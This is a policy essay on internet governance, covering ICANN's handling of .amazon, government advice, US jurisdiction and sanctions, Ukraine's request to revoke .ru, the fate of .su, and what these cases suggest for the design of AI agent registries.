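ICANN had also appointed an independent objector, a lawyer who could challenge applications in the public interest. He filed an objection on behalf of the people of the region, and an outside expert, Luca Radicati, rejected it in January 2014. Radicati found no evidence that the company's use of the name over nearly two decades, including in Brazil and Peru, had harmed the region. He also noted that nobody representing the region had applied for .amazon, and suggested .amazonia as an alternative. This reasoning is open to question because an application cost $185,000, which Brazil could have paid but an indigenous community could hardly have been expected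 to pay to protect its name.

Because Brazil and Peru had not filed an objection themselves, Radicati thought they did not strongly oppose the applications. He did not know that they had gone to the GAC instead. The United States had held out against a joint objection there until July 2013, when it announced that it would stay neutral. The GAC then advised ICANN by consensus to reject the applications, and a committee of ICANN's board did so in May 2014.

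Amazon filed for independent review in March 2016, in a case administered by the International Centre for Dispute Resolution. In July 2017 the panel found that the board had treated a strong presumption in favour of the governments' advice as if it were conclusive. The board had to give reasons even though the governments did not, and the panel found no good public policy reason in the board's records. It also criticised the GAC for refusing to let Amazon submit a written statement. One of the three arbitrators dissented in part, but according to the Internet Governance Project, all three agreed that the board could not accept the advice as conclusive.

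Amazon then asked for immediate approval. In a letter that CircleID (2017) published, it argued that no state had a "sovereign right under international or national law" to the name. But according to Domain Incite's *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal*, the panel had only told the board to reconsider and to give reasons if it refused again.

ICANN asked the GAC for its reasons in October 2017, then tried for a year and a half to get Amazon and the eight states to agree, without success. Amazon offered to keep up to 1,500 culturally sensitive names out of use and to let the states and their treaty organisation use names under .amazon for non-commercial purposes. In May 2019 the board found these commitments acceptable and saw no public policy reason to stop the applications, according to BTW Media. The domain entered the root in 2020, eight years after Amazon applied.

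The Internet Governance Project sees the case as government overreach. The governments asked for a right that neither the law nor ICANN's rules gave them, and they asked after Amazon had applied. They had a reasonable complaint about the rules, which protected the names of countries and capitals but overlooked a region that spans eight countries. However, a panel could not fix that by inventing a new rule for one applicant.

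Governments could delay the domain for years and win some concessions, but they could not stop it. They have much more power over names that are on the lists. In the .africa case, DotConnectAfrica won its independent review and still lost the domain, partly because the rules required African governments' support. A government that wants a veto therefore does better to have it written into the rules before anyone applies. Most applications never reach this stage, since governments advised against fewer than 20 of the more than 1,900 applications in that round.

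### What a refusal costs the board

The board has rejected governments' advice at least once. ICM Registry had wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography, since the early 2000s. In August 2005 the US Commerce Department, which then controlled changes to the root, received thousands of complaints and asked ICANN to delay the domain. ICANN rejected the bid in 2007. ICM then won an independent review, but many governments remained opposed. After months of formal consultation, the board approved the domain on 18 March 2011 and published its reasons for going against the GAC.

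BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* reports that nine directors voted for .xxx, three voted against and four abstained. Nine out of sixteen is 56%, so the same result would fall one vote short under the rule adopted in 2016. But .xxx might still pass today, because one of the abstainers might have voted yes if the outcome had depended on it.

Refusing government advice takes the board time and may lead to a lawsuit or review. It may also annoy officials who could regulate registries and registrars in their own countries. The board may therefore drop a proposal long before a vote if it expects governments to oppose it. BTW Media points out that outsiders cannot tell this apart from agreement, since the board does what governments want in both cases. It suggests that ICANN publish a record of each piece of advice, including what changed during consultation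 and how the directors voted.

A recent dispute shows that government pressure can also produce a better rule. In June 2023 the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advised ICANN to avoid auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, because non-commercial applicants usually have less money, and mentioned drawing lots as an alternative. The board replied a year later that it would be hard to classify applicants this way and that a lottery might be illegal. The two sides then asked the wider community for ideas. The *GAC Response on the Board's Proposed Path Forward on Auctions* (2024), from December of that year, was part of the exchange that led to a compromise. In January 2025 the board rejected the original advice and adopted the compromise.

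The result was the rule that let applicants name a replacement in advance. It helps applicants that are happy with a second choice, but does little for the community bid for .agent, whose case depends on that word. If the GAC had secured a lottery, the bid would have had roughly a one in thirteen chance against OpenAI, Google and the others, probably better than its chance in an auction.

### The law of the place where the operator sits

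The United States has one seat on the GAC, like any other country, but it has further influence because ICANN, its affiliate PTI and Verisign are all American.

ICANN has to answer to California's attorney general, whose letter probably helped stop the sale of .org. A letter from any other government could not have had the same effect.

US sanctions also bind ICANN. American organisations may not provide services to certain countries, companies and people without a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. ICANN's 2012 guidebook for domain applicants said ICANN had sought and received licences to serve residents of sanctioned countries, but warned that the office could refuse one. An Iranian company could therefore meet all of ICANN's criteria and still be denied a domain because the office refused a licence.

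The effects can spread beyond what the law requires. A community group that studied ICANN's legal position after the handover heard that some registrars outside the United States were also turning away customers from sanctioned countries, possibly because they had copied an American registrar's contract. In 2018 the group recommended that ICANN seek a general licence for its routine work and do its best to get individual licences in the meantime.

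The US government also limits what Verisign may charge for .com names, through an agreement it kept when it gave up its role in the root in 2016. In 2012 ICANN was willing to let the price keep rising by up to 7% in most years, but the Commerce Department froze it at $7.85 a name. In 2018 the department allowed increases of up to 7% in four of every six years, and by September 2024 the price had reached $10.26. There are roughly 160 million .com names, so each extra dollar brings Verisign about $160 million a year.

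A shopkeeper in Nairobi with a .com name has no vote in American elections, but American officials limit the price of the name. The shopkeeper has benefited, because the officials were stricter than ICANN, which removed the price cap on .org when it made that decision alone.

American courts also have power over names under .com. In 2012 US authorities in Maryland obtained a warrant for bodog.com, a gambling site registered through a Canadian company. The Canadian registrar could not protect the name, because Verisign could redirect it at the registry.

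### The attempt to seize .ir

*Weinstein v. Iran* was the most serious test of ICANN's exposure to the courts of its host country. Victims of terrorism and their relatives had won large judgments against Iran in American courts, and Iran had not paid. In 2014 they tried to collect by seizing Iran's country domain, .ir. They served their papers on ICANN because it keeps the record of who manages each top-level domain. They made similar claims to Syria's .sy and North Korea's .kp.

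ICANN argued that a country domain is not property that anyone can seize. A domain manager provides a service to the people who register names, and the domain's value depends on whether they keep using it. The trial court agreed with ICANN in November 2014, ruling that District of Columbia law did not allow the seizure of country domains.

The appeals court ruled for ICANN again in August 2016, but for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that .ir was property and that Iran had an interest in it. Even so, American law allowed the judges to protect people who were not responsible for the terrorism. A forced transfer would have harmed everyone with a name under .ir. It would also have harmed ICANN, because other countries might have stopped trusting its root and set up their own. The US government had supported ICANN in the case.

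Iran kept its domain, but on narrow grounds. The judges did not decide whether a country domain is property, so another court still could. They relied on the harm a seizure would do to others, which might be much smaller for a little-used domain.

### Whether one host can be neutral

The American record on the root itself is fairly good. The domains of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba stayed in the root while those countries were under US sanctions, and the US government never used its control before 2016 to remove a country from the root. In *Weinstein*, it sided against American victims of terrorism to keep the root stable. ICANN, which is based in the United States, also refused Ukraine's 2022 request to remove Russia's domains while the US was arming Ukraine.

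But a different administration could make each of these choices differently. Foreign governments, especially those on bad terms with Washington, have good reason to doubt a promise that the host can withdraw. The .xxx letter shows that the United States sometimes used its position to influence a decision.

Immunity from the host country's law would be one solution. Switzerland gives it to the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Brazil wanted ICANN to have at least partial immunity from American law. But the same law also protects people from ICANN. The Empowered Community can go to court only because it is an association under California law, and claimants need courts to enforce a panel's ruling. If ICANN had been immune, it could have ignored the attorney general's objections to the .org sale.

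Moving ICANN to another country would subject it to that country's law instead. AFRINIC is based in Mauritius, whose government has no ambition to dominate the internet, yet one company's lawsuits there paralysed it for years. A good host needs courts that are hard to misuse as well as a government that shows restraint.

It may be more practical to limit what any one host country can do. Organisations in four countries run the root servers, which already limits each country's power to some extent. But ICANN, PTI and Verisign, which keep the root's records, all have to obey American courts.

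### The case for the United Nations

Some governments would rather put the root under an organisation that belongs to all states. The usual candidate is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where each of the 194 member states has one vote. The ITU currently has little to do with ICANN. Its standards arm is one of four bodies that pass technical information to ICANN's board, and the four are not allowed to give policy advice as a group.

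Supporters start from the principle that states are equal. The second meeting of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, in Tunis in 2005, agreed that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. That is hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which one government can approve sanctions licences and regulate the price of .com. Poorer countries can also see an advantage in an organisation where their vote counts the same as America's, whereas ICANN gives most influence to people who can afford to attend constantly. Elected governments can also claim to represent the shoppers and small businesses who never attend ICANN meetings.

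Opponents answer that many governments were not elected, and that some want control over names to control what people publish. States also find it hard to agree. At the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 signed its revised telecommunications treaty and 55 did not, including the United States and Britain. Costerton warned that many people confuse the technical systems behind the internet with the content on it, and that this confusion could break up a system that works well. As head of ICANN, she had an obvious interest in keeping the two apart.

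Equal votes would not necessarily help small groups of states either. The eight Amazon countries could get the GAC's support as long as nobody objected. In an organisation that decided by majority, they would have needed about 90 more votes, and Amazon's home government could have lobbied against them.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the summit. It did not transfer ICANN's work to the ITU. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but gave it no power to decide policy. The review also called for the forum to have a track for governments and a stronger secretariat.

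Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, think the summit process was wise to avoid a treaty and leave technical standards to others. But they concede that its main weakness is that twenty years of talk produced few concrete results, which is the strongest argument for an institution that can make decisions. The concession is more telling because two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies that would prefer that the UN not write their standards.

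### The same host again

Most of the leading agent systems are based in the United States, as ICANN is. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agent2Agent and the Agent Name Service (ANS), is American, and so are all eight companies that control the Agentic AI Foundation's board. One exception is the Agent Network Protocol, which Chinese developers started and which lets agents identify themselves without a central registry.

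The Linux Foundation has already had to deal with sanctions. In October 2024, about a dozen Russian programmers lost their posts as maintainers of Linux, the operating system at the centre of the foundation's work, because of legal compliance requirements. They could still download, copy and modify the code, but they no longer had a formal say in what went into the official version.

Something similar would probably happen with agents. Sanctions would have little effect on the MCP specification, since anyone can read it. They would matter more for a service such as GoDaddy's ANS registry, which has a relationship with each customer and might have to turn away an Iranian hotel or a sanctioned Russian bank. The hotel could register with an authority in another country, but other services would recognise its agent only if that authority was on their list of trusted authorities.

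It is unclear whether an American organisation could keep such an authority on its list. US sanctions law largely exempts published information, and a list of names and keys looks like information. But the list exists to make others accept the authority's certificates, so officials might treat it as a service. The people who write the ANS rules should get an answer from the Treasury before anyone depends on the list, as ICANN's community group tried to do with its proposal for a general licence.

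In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are mostly voluntary, and the plan relies on companies to do much of the work. But the announcement also spoke of securing American dominance in technology, whereas in 1998 the Commerce Department had promised to give up control of the root. The talk of dominance makes it harder for American stewards of agent protocols to persuade other countries that they are neutral.

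Agents cross borders easily. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people run on their own machines, had more than 135,000 publicly exposed installations in 82 countries, according to a count cited in *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026). The paper compares five sets of rules and standards, including NIST's initiative and the EU AI Act, and concludes that even together they would not provide institutions for agents that deal with each other across the whole internet. The comparison relies on a sociological checklist from the 1950s, so its exact scores mean little. But the gap is real, because most of these frameworks apply to a company that deploys agents, not to a registry that companies in dozens of countries share.

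The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and plans another in New York in May 2027. Its four themes are the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access, safety, and human rights, so agent registries are at most a small part of its agenda. Pielemeier and colleagues urge the UN to encourage participation in existing standards bodies but not to try to govern them.

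Some experienced participants doubt that governments and companies would agree on much more. At a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves. William Drake, an internet governance scholar (not the Drake who designed an agent registry), warned against assuming that people want international rules just because a new technology raises problems. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), the speakers recommended starting where AI and the internet meet, because needs and incentives may be clearer there. Agent registries fit that description well, because companies that want their agents to deal with strangers abroad have their own reason to agree on a common way to identify agents.

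### Advice, seats or no formal role

The founders of an agent registry can give governments a right to advise and receive a reply, reserved seats, or no formal role. A health ministry, for example, might want a shared registry to refuse any agent that sells prescription medicines without a pharmacy licence. Many governments would sympathise, but they disagree about which medicines need a prescription and whose pharmacy licences to accept.

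If governments can only advise, the ministry has to publish its request and persuade others to support it. The registry must answer by a deadline and give reasons. It might refuse to judge pharmacies itself but agree to add a field to each entry where a regulator can confirm a licence. Shops and banks in every country could then decide what to require. The GAC's advice about auctions led to a similar compromise.

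If governments have seats, a ministry can vote only if its government holds one. Brazil's national internet steering committee gives nine of its 21 seats to the government and the rest to business, civil society and research. That works because Brazil has only one national government. A global registry with nine government seats would leave out more than 180 countries, and the ones it included would soon be accused of trading votes. ICANN avoids the problem by barring government officials from serving as directors.

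If governments have no formal role in the agent registry, as at the IETF, a ministry can send an expert to argue its case like anyone else. The registry may decide faster and with less diplomacy. But the ministry can also order companies in its country to reject certain agents, and if the registry is based there, it can order the registry directly. The host government then has a power that other governments lack, and they have no agreed way to respond.

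| Design | What governments can do | Where it exists | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with a duty to reply | Object together and get a reasoned answer | ICANN's GAC | Delay, and quiet pressure before a vote |
| Reserved seats | Vote on the rules | Brazil's steering committee | Fights over which states get seats |
| No formal role | Argue as individuals, or pass laws | The IETF | The host state has the most influence |

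Letting governments give advice that the registry must answer seems the best starting point for a registry that many countries use. ICANN's bylaws now require the GAC to give reasons for its advice, which it did not have to do in the .amazon case, and a registry should copy that rule. But it should change ICANN's process to let the people affected respond before the committee decides. The registry should also have a firm deadline, perhaps 60 days, because an agent business cannot wait eight years.

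Governments' advice should also be limited to general rules. A committee of 180 governments is much too slow to deal with one dangerous agent, and its members would be tempted to use it against foreign competitors' agents. A police force or regulator that wants a particular agent off the list should submit evidence through the same urgent process as any other complainant, and the agent's owner should have the same right to appeal. If a court orders the registry to act, the registry should publish the order wherever the law allows, so that users in other countries can tell whether the decision came from the registry's rules or from its host country.

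## What happens when a state rejects the shared system

ICANN tries to stay out of disputes between states by leaving political questions to other organisations. A war and the case of a country that no longer exists have tested this approach. Several governments now keep enough control at home to manage without ICANN if they had to.

### Which places get a country domain

ICANN relies on ISO 3166-1 to determine which places can have country domains in the root. This standard, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), assigns two-letter codes to countries and territories. Sweden's code is SE, so its domain is .se.

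Jon Postel adopted the ISO country list in RFC 1591, a March 1994 memo on how he delegated domains, and wrote that IANA was "not in the business of deciding" what is a country. According to ICANNWiki, he picked the list because ISO already had a procedure for deciding who belonged on it. ICANN's *The lives of country code domains* gives the same reason and adds that ISO runs the standard under guidance from the United Nations.

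RFC 1591 also leaves the running of each domain to a local manager, who is supposed to act as a trustee for the country's people and the wider internet. ICANN therefore avoids judging whether a place is a country or whether its domain has good rules.

ICANN follows ISO's list of country codes when it assigns country domains, and the results can look odd. Palestine got the code PS in 1999 and the domain .ps soon afterwards, although it was not a member of the UN. Kosovo has no ISO code and so no country domain, although about a hundred states recognise it. Taiwan has .tw, but ISO lists it as a province of China. People who object have to complain to ISO or the UN, because ICANN doesn't decide what is on the list. This doesn't make the outcome fair to Kosovo, but it sends the dispute to organisations that have to deal with such questions anyway.

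### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive. Fedorov (2022) argued that Russian propaganda websites had made the war's atrocities possible, and asked ICANN to:

- revoke .ru, .рф (Russia's domain in Cyrillic) and .su (the old Soviet domain), permanently or temporarily
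- help to cancel the security certificates of websites under those domains
- shut down four root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

Fedorov hoped users would then look for reliable information under other domains. He also asked RIPE NCC, the regional registry for internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

Marby refused on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes most of his reasons. For country domains, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised people in the country concerned, and its policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Marby argued that the system could not work if one state could request changes to another's domain, and that trying this would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. He also wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions.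 ICANN does not control access to the internet or what people publish there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

ICANN said it lacked the power to act on the other two requests, because outside companies issue certificates and independent operators run the root servers (Neylon, 2022, *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*).

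The answer about root servers was incomplete. Fedorov gave the same internet address for all four machines, which belongs to the root server that ICANN runs. An engineer on the NANOG mailing list thought ICANN could conceivably shut these machines down on its own, but other operators had many more in Russia. Even with no root servers in Russia, lookups there would have been only slightly slower. ICANN could have granted this request, but doing so would have had almost no effect.

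ICANN could also technically have deleted .ru by telling Verisign to publish a root zone without it, but its own policies did not allow this. Deletion would have affected nearly five million .ru names, including those of hospitals, small shops and critics of the war. It would have had much less effect on Russian propaganda at home, because Russia already had a national system that could keep .ru working inside the country.

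RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March to delete the Russian entries from its records. It said that it had no mandate to do so and had to follow Dutch law and its members' policies. It added that network operators use the records to work out where traffic comes from, so deleting the entries would have made it harder for them to decide whose traffic to block. It promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if the war stopped them from paying their bills.

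### Whether neutrality helps the aggressor

Some Ukrainians saw the refusals as abandonment. Oksana Prykhodko, a civil society participant in Kyiv, which was under bombardment, wrote to ICANN's At-Large mailing list (2022) that Ukraine had received satellite terminals from Elon Musk but no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. She described the request as an attempt to save the free internet.

Her complaint points to a weakness in neutrality. If one side is bombing the other's networks, a registry that treats both alike leaves the stronger side with every advantage it already has. ICANN also accepts some political limits, such as American sanctions law, so it could not claim that politics never affects its work.

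The best argument against deleting .ru is that it would have hurt Russians who had no say in the war and set a precedent. If ICANN had removed Russia's domain at Ukraine's request, other governments would have asked it to remove their enemies' domains, and ICANN would have had to judge each conflict. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked* reports that Michele Neylon, who runs an Irish registrar, warned that deleting the domain would encourage Russia and others to build alternatives to the current internet. The American judges who refused to hand over Iran's domain in *Weinstein v. Iran* feared similar consequences.

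These refusals were convincing in 2022 partly because deletion would have worked badly. They would have been less convincing if it could have stopped an attack.

ICANN was neutral about the root but not about the war in Ukraine. Earlier Domain Incite reports, listed on the same page as *ru ready to crash as Draconian new rules come in*, record that ICANN gave $1 million to a relief organisation helping Ukrainians and let Ukraine's government denounce the invasion at a public meeting. The Russian registry, which usually paid ICANN $50,000 a year, paid nothing in the year to June 2023.

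### What companies did instead

Other internet organizations and companies imposed their own sanctions on Russia. CENTR, the association of European country registries, suspended its Russian member on 1 March 2022. GoDaddy and Namecheap cut off Russian customers, and 101domain stopped accepting new ones, although American sanctions did not cover domain names.

Many Russians moved their domain names to Russia's .ru domain. The number of .ru names grew by 10.3% in 2023, to 5.4 million, and the registry's director named sanctions pressure as one of the main causes. The total had passed 6.1 million by August 2026.

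In June 2026 GlobalSign, which issues website certificates, began another round of revoking those held by Russian organisations. ComNews' *Домены РФ перейдут на сертификаты Минцифры после отключения от GlobalSign* (2026) cites a market source who put GlobalSign's share in Russia at no more than 5% and expected only brief interruptions until the sites got certificates from Russia's digital ministry. The main Western browsers do not trust the ministry's certificates by default, so visitors from abroad may see warnings.

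ICANN's defenders predicted that cutting Russia off would strengthen Russia's own systems, and the partial cut-offs did. But Russians could still reach the rest of the internet while they changed suppliers. Removing .ru from the root would have been a bigger shock, and nobody can tell from these cases how Russia would have adapted.

### The domain of a country that no longer exists

The Soviet Union got .su on 19 September 1990, fifteen months before it dissolved. ISO removed SU from its main list of country codes in 1992, and ICANN said in 2003 that it intended to retire the domain. The domain still works and has about 110,000 registered names.

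.su survived because its supporters got help from ISO, whose list of country codes ICANN relies on. In 2007 ICANN explained that .su could stay only if ISO put the code back on the list or reserved it as an exception, as it had done for UK (Britain's official code is GB). In 2008 one of the Moscow companies behind .su persuaded ISO to make that exception. It appears to be the only private body ever to have done so (Murphy, *Maybe now's the time for ICANN to start dismantling the Soviet Union*, 2022).

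ICANN adopted a formal policy for retiring country-code domains in September 2022. According to IANA's *Retirement of a Country-code Top-level Domain (ccTLD)*, when a country loses its code, IANA notifies the domain's manager and deletes the domain after five years, or ten at most. Wanting to keep the domain is not grounds for an extension.

Whether this applies to .su has been in dispute ever since. ICANN's chair had said in March 2022 that the Soviet Union was no longer eligible for a country domain. In early 2025 ICANN reportedly told the registry in private that it planned to retire .su by 2030. The registry's public reply, RosNIIROS's *Statement on .SU ccTLD status* (2025), said that it had received no formal notice and that SU was still on ISO's list of exceptions. ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Lindqvist, confirmed that ICANN had sent none and had no timeline for one.

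IANA then asked the country domain managers' council at ICANN how to read the policy, and the council answered in April 2025 in a letter signed by its chair, Reynoso (2025). According to the ccNSO Council's *Draft Response clarification ccTLD retirement policy* (2025), the policy applies only where ISO has removed a code from both its main list and its list of exceptions. SU is still on the list of exceptions, so ICANN probably cannot use the policy against .su unless ISO takes SU off that list.

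CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union’s Domain* reports that the registry received formal notice in February 2025, which conflicts with Lindqvist's statement. IANA's procedure also calls for the public record to show when a domain is due for retirement, but IANA's *Delegation Record for .SU*, last updated on 5 August 2026, has no such mark.

Relying on an outside list let ICANN avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union was a country, but it also left ICANN with no say when a company with a commercial interest in the domain got the list changed. The domain's ambiguous status has also been convenient, because a formal notice to retire it would have started a fight with Moscow. In the 2017 *SU domain administration comment*, Vadim Mikhaylov of the Foundation for Internet Development, the company that promoted .su, warned that retiring the domain without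 agreement could harm the DNS worldwide.

### Russia tightens its control

While ICANN and the registry argued over the rules, Russia brought .su under state control. A 2019 order from Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, made .su part of the "Russian national domain zone" along with .ru and .рф. Under a law that took effect on 1 September 2026, owners of names in all three domains must identify themselves through Gosuslugi, the government's online services portal.

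The change is gradual. The detailed rules were still a draft in late August, according to the consultancy B1's *Identification of domain name administrators* (2026). Some registrars may keep the old procedure until 18 January 2027, according to a notice from the reseller Domgate (2026). Foreign owners may struggle to get an account or be unwilling to give the Russian government their documents. At the end of 2023, Russians held 85% of .ru names. If that share has not changed, about 900,000 names belong to people elsewhere.

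New draft rules described in Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026) go further. The digital ministry, with the approval of the Federal Security Service, would set the rules for registrars, which would have to suspend a name immediately when Roskomnadzor or the security agencies ordered it. If a registrar did not respond within three hours, the operator of the top-level domain could suspend the name. The ministry says it would use immediate suspension selectively.

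If a newspaper in exile publishes under a .ru name, Roskomnadzor can block the site inside Russia, but readers in Berlin or Tbilisi can still open it. If the registry suspends the name, the address stops working for them too, because .ru is in the common root and resolvers everywhere query Russia's registry for names under it. The newspaper can avoid this by moving to .com or another foreign domain, but it will lose readers who know only the old address.

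The neutrality rule that stopped ICANN from deleting .ru at Ukraine's request also stops it from protecting a Russian journalist from the Russian registry.

### Degrees of exit

A state can take control of names at home without leaving the common root.

| What the state does | Effect at home | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Orders providers to block foreign names | The sites disappear for most users | None |
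| Suspends names under its own domain | The sites disappear | The sites disappear |
| Keeps its own copy of the root zone | None until the copy changes or foreign links fail | None |
| Runs a root with different contents | Some names work only at home or lead to different sites | Users cannot reach the home-only names |

Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 made network operators install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor filter and reroute traffic. It also created a national domain name system, which operators have had to use since 2021. The system holds a copy of the records that resolvers would otherwise fetch from abroad. As long as the copy matches the original, users notice nothing. If somebody removed .ru from the root or cut the cables connecting Russia to the rest of the internet, Russian names could still work inside Russia.

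A state that runs its own copy of the root has another way to censor, since it can leave out a name or change where the name leads. DNSSEC would expose these changes, but a government that controls internet providers can order them to stop checking signatures or to install its own key.

Keeping a separate system running is difficult. In January 2024, Russia's registry made a mistake while changing its signing keys, and .ru names failed for about two hours. A country with its own root would face the same risk there too.

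Iran has also prepared for partial isolation. When its government cut off most foreign traffic for about a week in November 2019, many domestic services kept running. North Korea keeps most of its people on a domestic network. But .ir and .kp remain in the root, because even these governments want some of their websites visible abroad.

China has tried to change the shared system as well as control its own part of it. Its registry offered names under .中国 ("China") that worked mainly inside the country for several years before ICANN added the domain to the root in 2010. That decision removed one reason for China to run a separate root. China had shown that a large country could make a domain useful even if it worked mainly at home, which gave it bargaining power that a small country would have lacked.

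In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a design called New IP at the ITU. It would have replaced the basic protocols that carry data across the internet, rather than the list of names. Its backers wanted better performance for uses such as remote surgery. Critics feared that network operators, many of them state-owned, could more easily identify and cut off users. The ITU did not adopt it. Even if it had, other countries would have had to install new equipment before New IP was much use between them.

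Russian officials have asked for the "internationalization" of internet governance. ICANN replied that governments and international organisations already have a role, and that UN agreements have endorsed the multistakeholder approach.

### Alternative roots and what leaving costs

Individuals can leave the shared root more easily than states because anyone can change a computer's settings. OpenNIC, a volunteer project that began in 2000, serves the ordinary root's names and adds its own, such as .geek. Handshake, which launched in 2020, uses a blockchain to record who owns top-level names, so no organisation like ICANN can take one away.

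Blockchain naming systems can issue conflicting versions of the same name, a problem the Internet Architecture Board described in 2000. In 2022 Unstoppable Domains, which sold .wallet names on one blockchain, sued people who were selling .wallet names on another, Handshake. Each system could claim to have issued its names properly, and no common authority could choose between them. Most users could not reach either system's .wallet names in an ordinary browser.

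A state that leaves the shared system mainly harms its own users. If a country with a share *s* of the world's internet users leaves completely, each of its users loses contact with a share 1 − *s* of everyone online, while each user elsewhere loses contact with only a share *s*. The loss for each user in the country is therefore (1 − *s*)/*s* times the loss for each user elsewhere.

Russia has roughly 130 million of the world's 6 billion internet users, or about 2%. If it left the shared system, the average Russian would lose about 45 times as many contacts as the average foreigner. For China, with 1.1 billion users, the ratio is about 4.5. This is one reason a Chinese exit is more plausible than a Russian one.

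The model's estimate of the loss is too high, because people use the internet mostly in their own language and country. If Russia left the shared system, a Russian who shops, banks and reads the news on Russian sites might notice little, though an exporter could lose every foreign customer. Controlling the internet within its borders gives a government most of what it wants without cutting exporters off from those customers, so few governments have a reason to leave the shared system.

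### When a government wants a whole country's agents revoked

Suppose a registry lists a million AI agents, and 40,000 belong to owners in a country that has just invaded its neighbour. Hotels, banks and suppliers abroad accept only agents on the list. The neighbour's government asks the registry to revoke all 40,000 registrations, because some of the agents are buying weapons parts and others are probing its power grid.

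The registry could not give the government all the answers ICANN gave Fedorov. His requests concerned several organisations because no single one controls names, certificates, addresses and root servers. Under the Agent Name Service (ANS), a registration authority admits agents and oversees their identity certificates, so one organisation could do most of what the government wants. The registry also lists each agent separately, so it could remove them individually, whereas ICANN has a single entry for .ru and could only remove the whole domain or leave it in place.

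If the registry agrees, it must first decide which agents count as being from the country. The owner's address, the agent's domain and the location of its server may point to different countries. A weapons buyer could register through a firm in a third country within days, while a family hotel might have no such option. The attackers may not be using registered agents at all. If 400 of the 40,000 agents are involved in the war, the registry would revoke 99 uninvolved agents for each involved one. Under the current ANS draft, it could not reverse the revocations after the war, and every owner would have to register again.

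If the registry refuses outright, the 400 keep their standing. That refusal would be harder to defend than ICANN's, because revoking their standing would directly stop transactions. The registry's home government might also respond with a law ordering it to act, which would leave foreign users wondering whose orders it will follow next.

A registry could instead investigate particular agents. At 20 cases a day each, ten reviewers could check 400 accusations in two days. 

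The registry could suspend agents accused of an attack in progress while reviewers check each case. These checks protect most honest owners, but they are slow if the government names all 40,000, and reviewers will have trouble testing evidence that an army wants to keep secret.

RIPE NCC's argument suggests that the registry could instead keep every entry and show who is responsible for each agent and where that owner is registered. A bank could then refuse agents from the invading country while a medical charity continued to deal with them. If the registry deleted the entries, services that accept unregistered agents would know less about the agents they deal with. The weakness of keeping them is that businesses often exclude more people than they need to. Several registrars dropped Russian customers when no sanctions required it, and a country field would let a hotel chain exclude a whole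 nationality with one setting.

Finally, the registry could copy the ISO method and follow an outside list, such as UN Security Council sanctions, so that it would not have to judge the war itself. But the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, as Russia did to block a resolution condemning its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The countries most able to start large wars could therefore keep themselves off the list.

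The least harmful approach seems to be to keep the entries and act against particular agents when there is evidence against them. The registry should write this into its rules before a war begins, because any rule it adopts afterwards will look like taking a side.

### Whether leaving is cheaper for agents

A government that objects to the registry's answer could set up its own registry. Leaving the shared system is easier for agents than for domain names in several ways, and the difficulty of leaving is one of the four factors that determine whether a system is a control point.

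Few services depend on any agent registry yet, so a country that leaves now gives up little. Agents can also use several protocols at once. Two internet roots conflict when they give the same name to different owners, but agent registries can avoid this if each adds its own prefix to the names it assigns.

Rival designs already exist, including the Agent Network Protocol and the Agent Collaboration Protocols, which researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed in 2025 to cover registration, discovery and tool use. ITU groups have also started to work on standards for agents. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law, but governments that prefer standards set by an organisation of states could do that.

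National pride may matter as much as the technology. A government that splits the domain name system has to explain why its citizens can no longer reach foreign sites, but a government can present a national AI model as independence and could describe a national agent registry the same way.

One contributor to CircleID expects AI companies to bypass the DNS with private networks and addressing systems that don't use readable names. The article cites a projection that agents will produce more than 80% of internet traffic, but doesn't give its source. Machines may not need memorable names, but anyone dealing with an unfamiliar agent still needs to know who is responsible for it. CircleID's *Will AI Make Domain Names More Essential Than Ever?* instead predicts that agents will increase demand for trusted identities and stable addresses. ANS and DNSid slightly support this view, since their designers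 chose to build on domain names.

Chinese companies have so far shown little wish to separate. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2025 because it gave their customers access to existing tools. If agents split along national lines, they will probably do so over whose certificates to accept, because differences between protocols are easier to overcome. A program can translate messages between protocols, but it cannot make a German bank trust a certificate from a Chinese registry.

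### One registry or many

National registries that recognise each other would suit governments that want control at home and companies that want to trade abroad. The European Union does something similar for electronic signatures. Each member state publishes a list of the providers it has approved, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. Every member state must recognise qualified signatures from the others. But EU members share laws and a court, which most countries do not.

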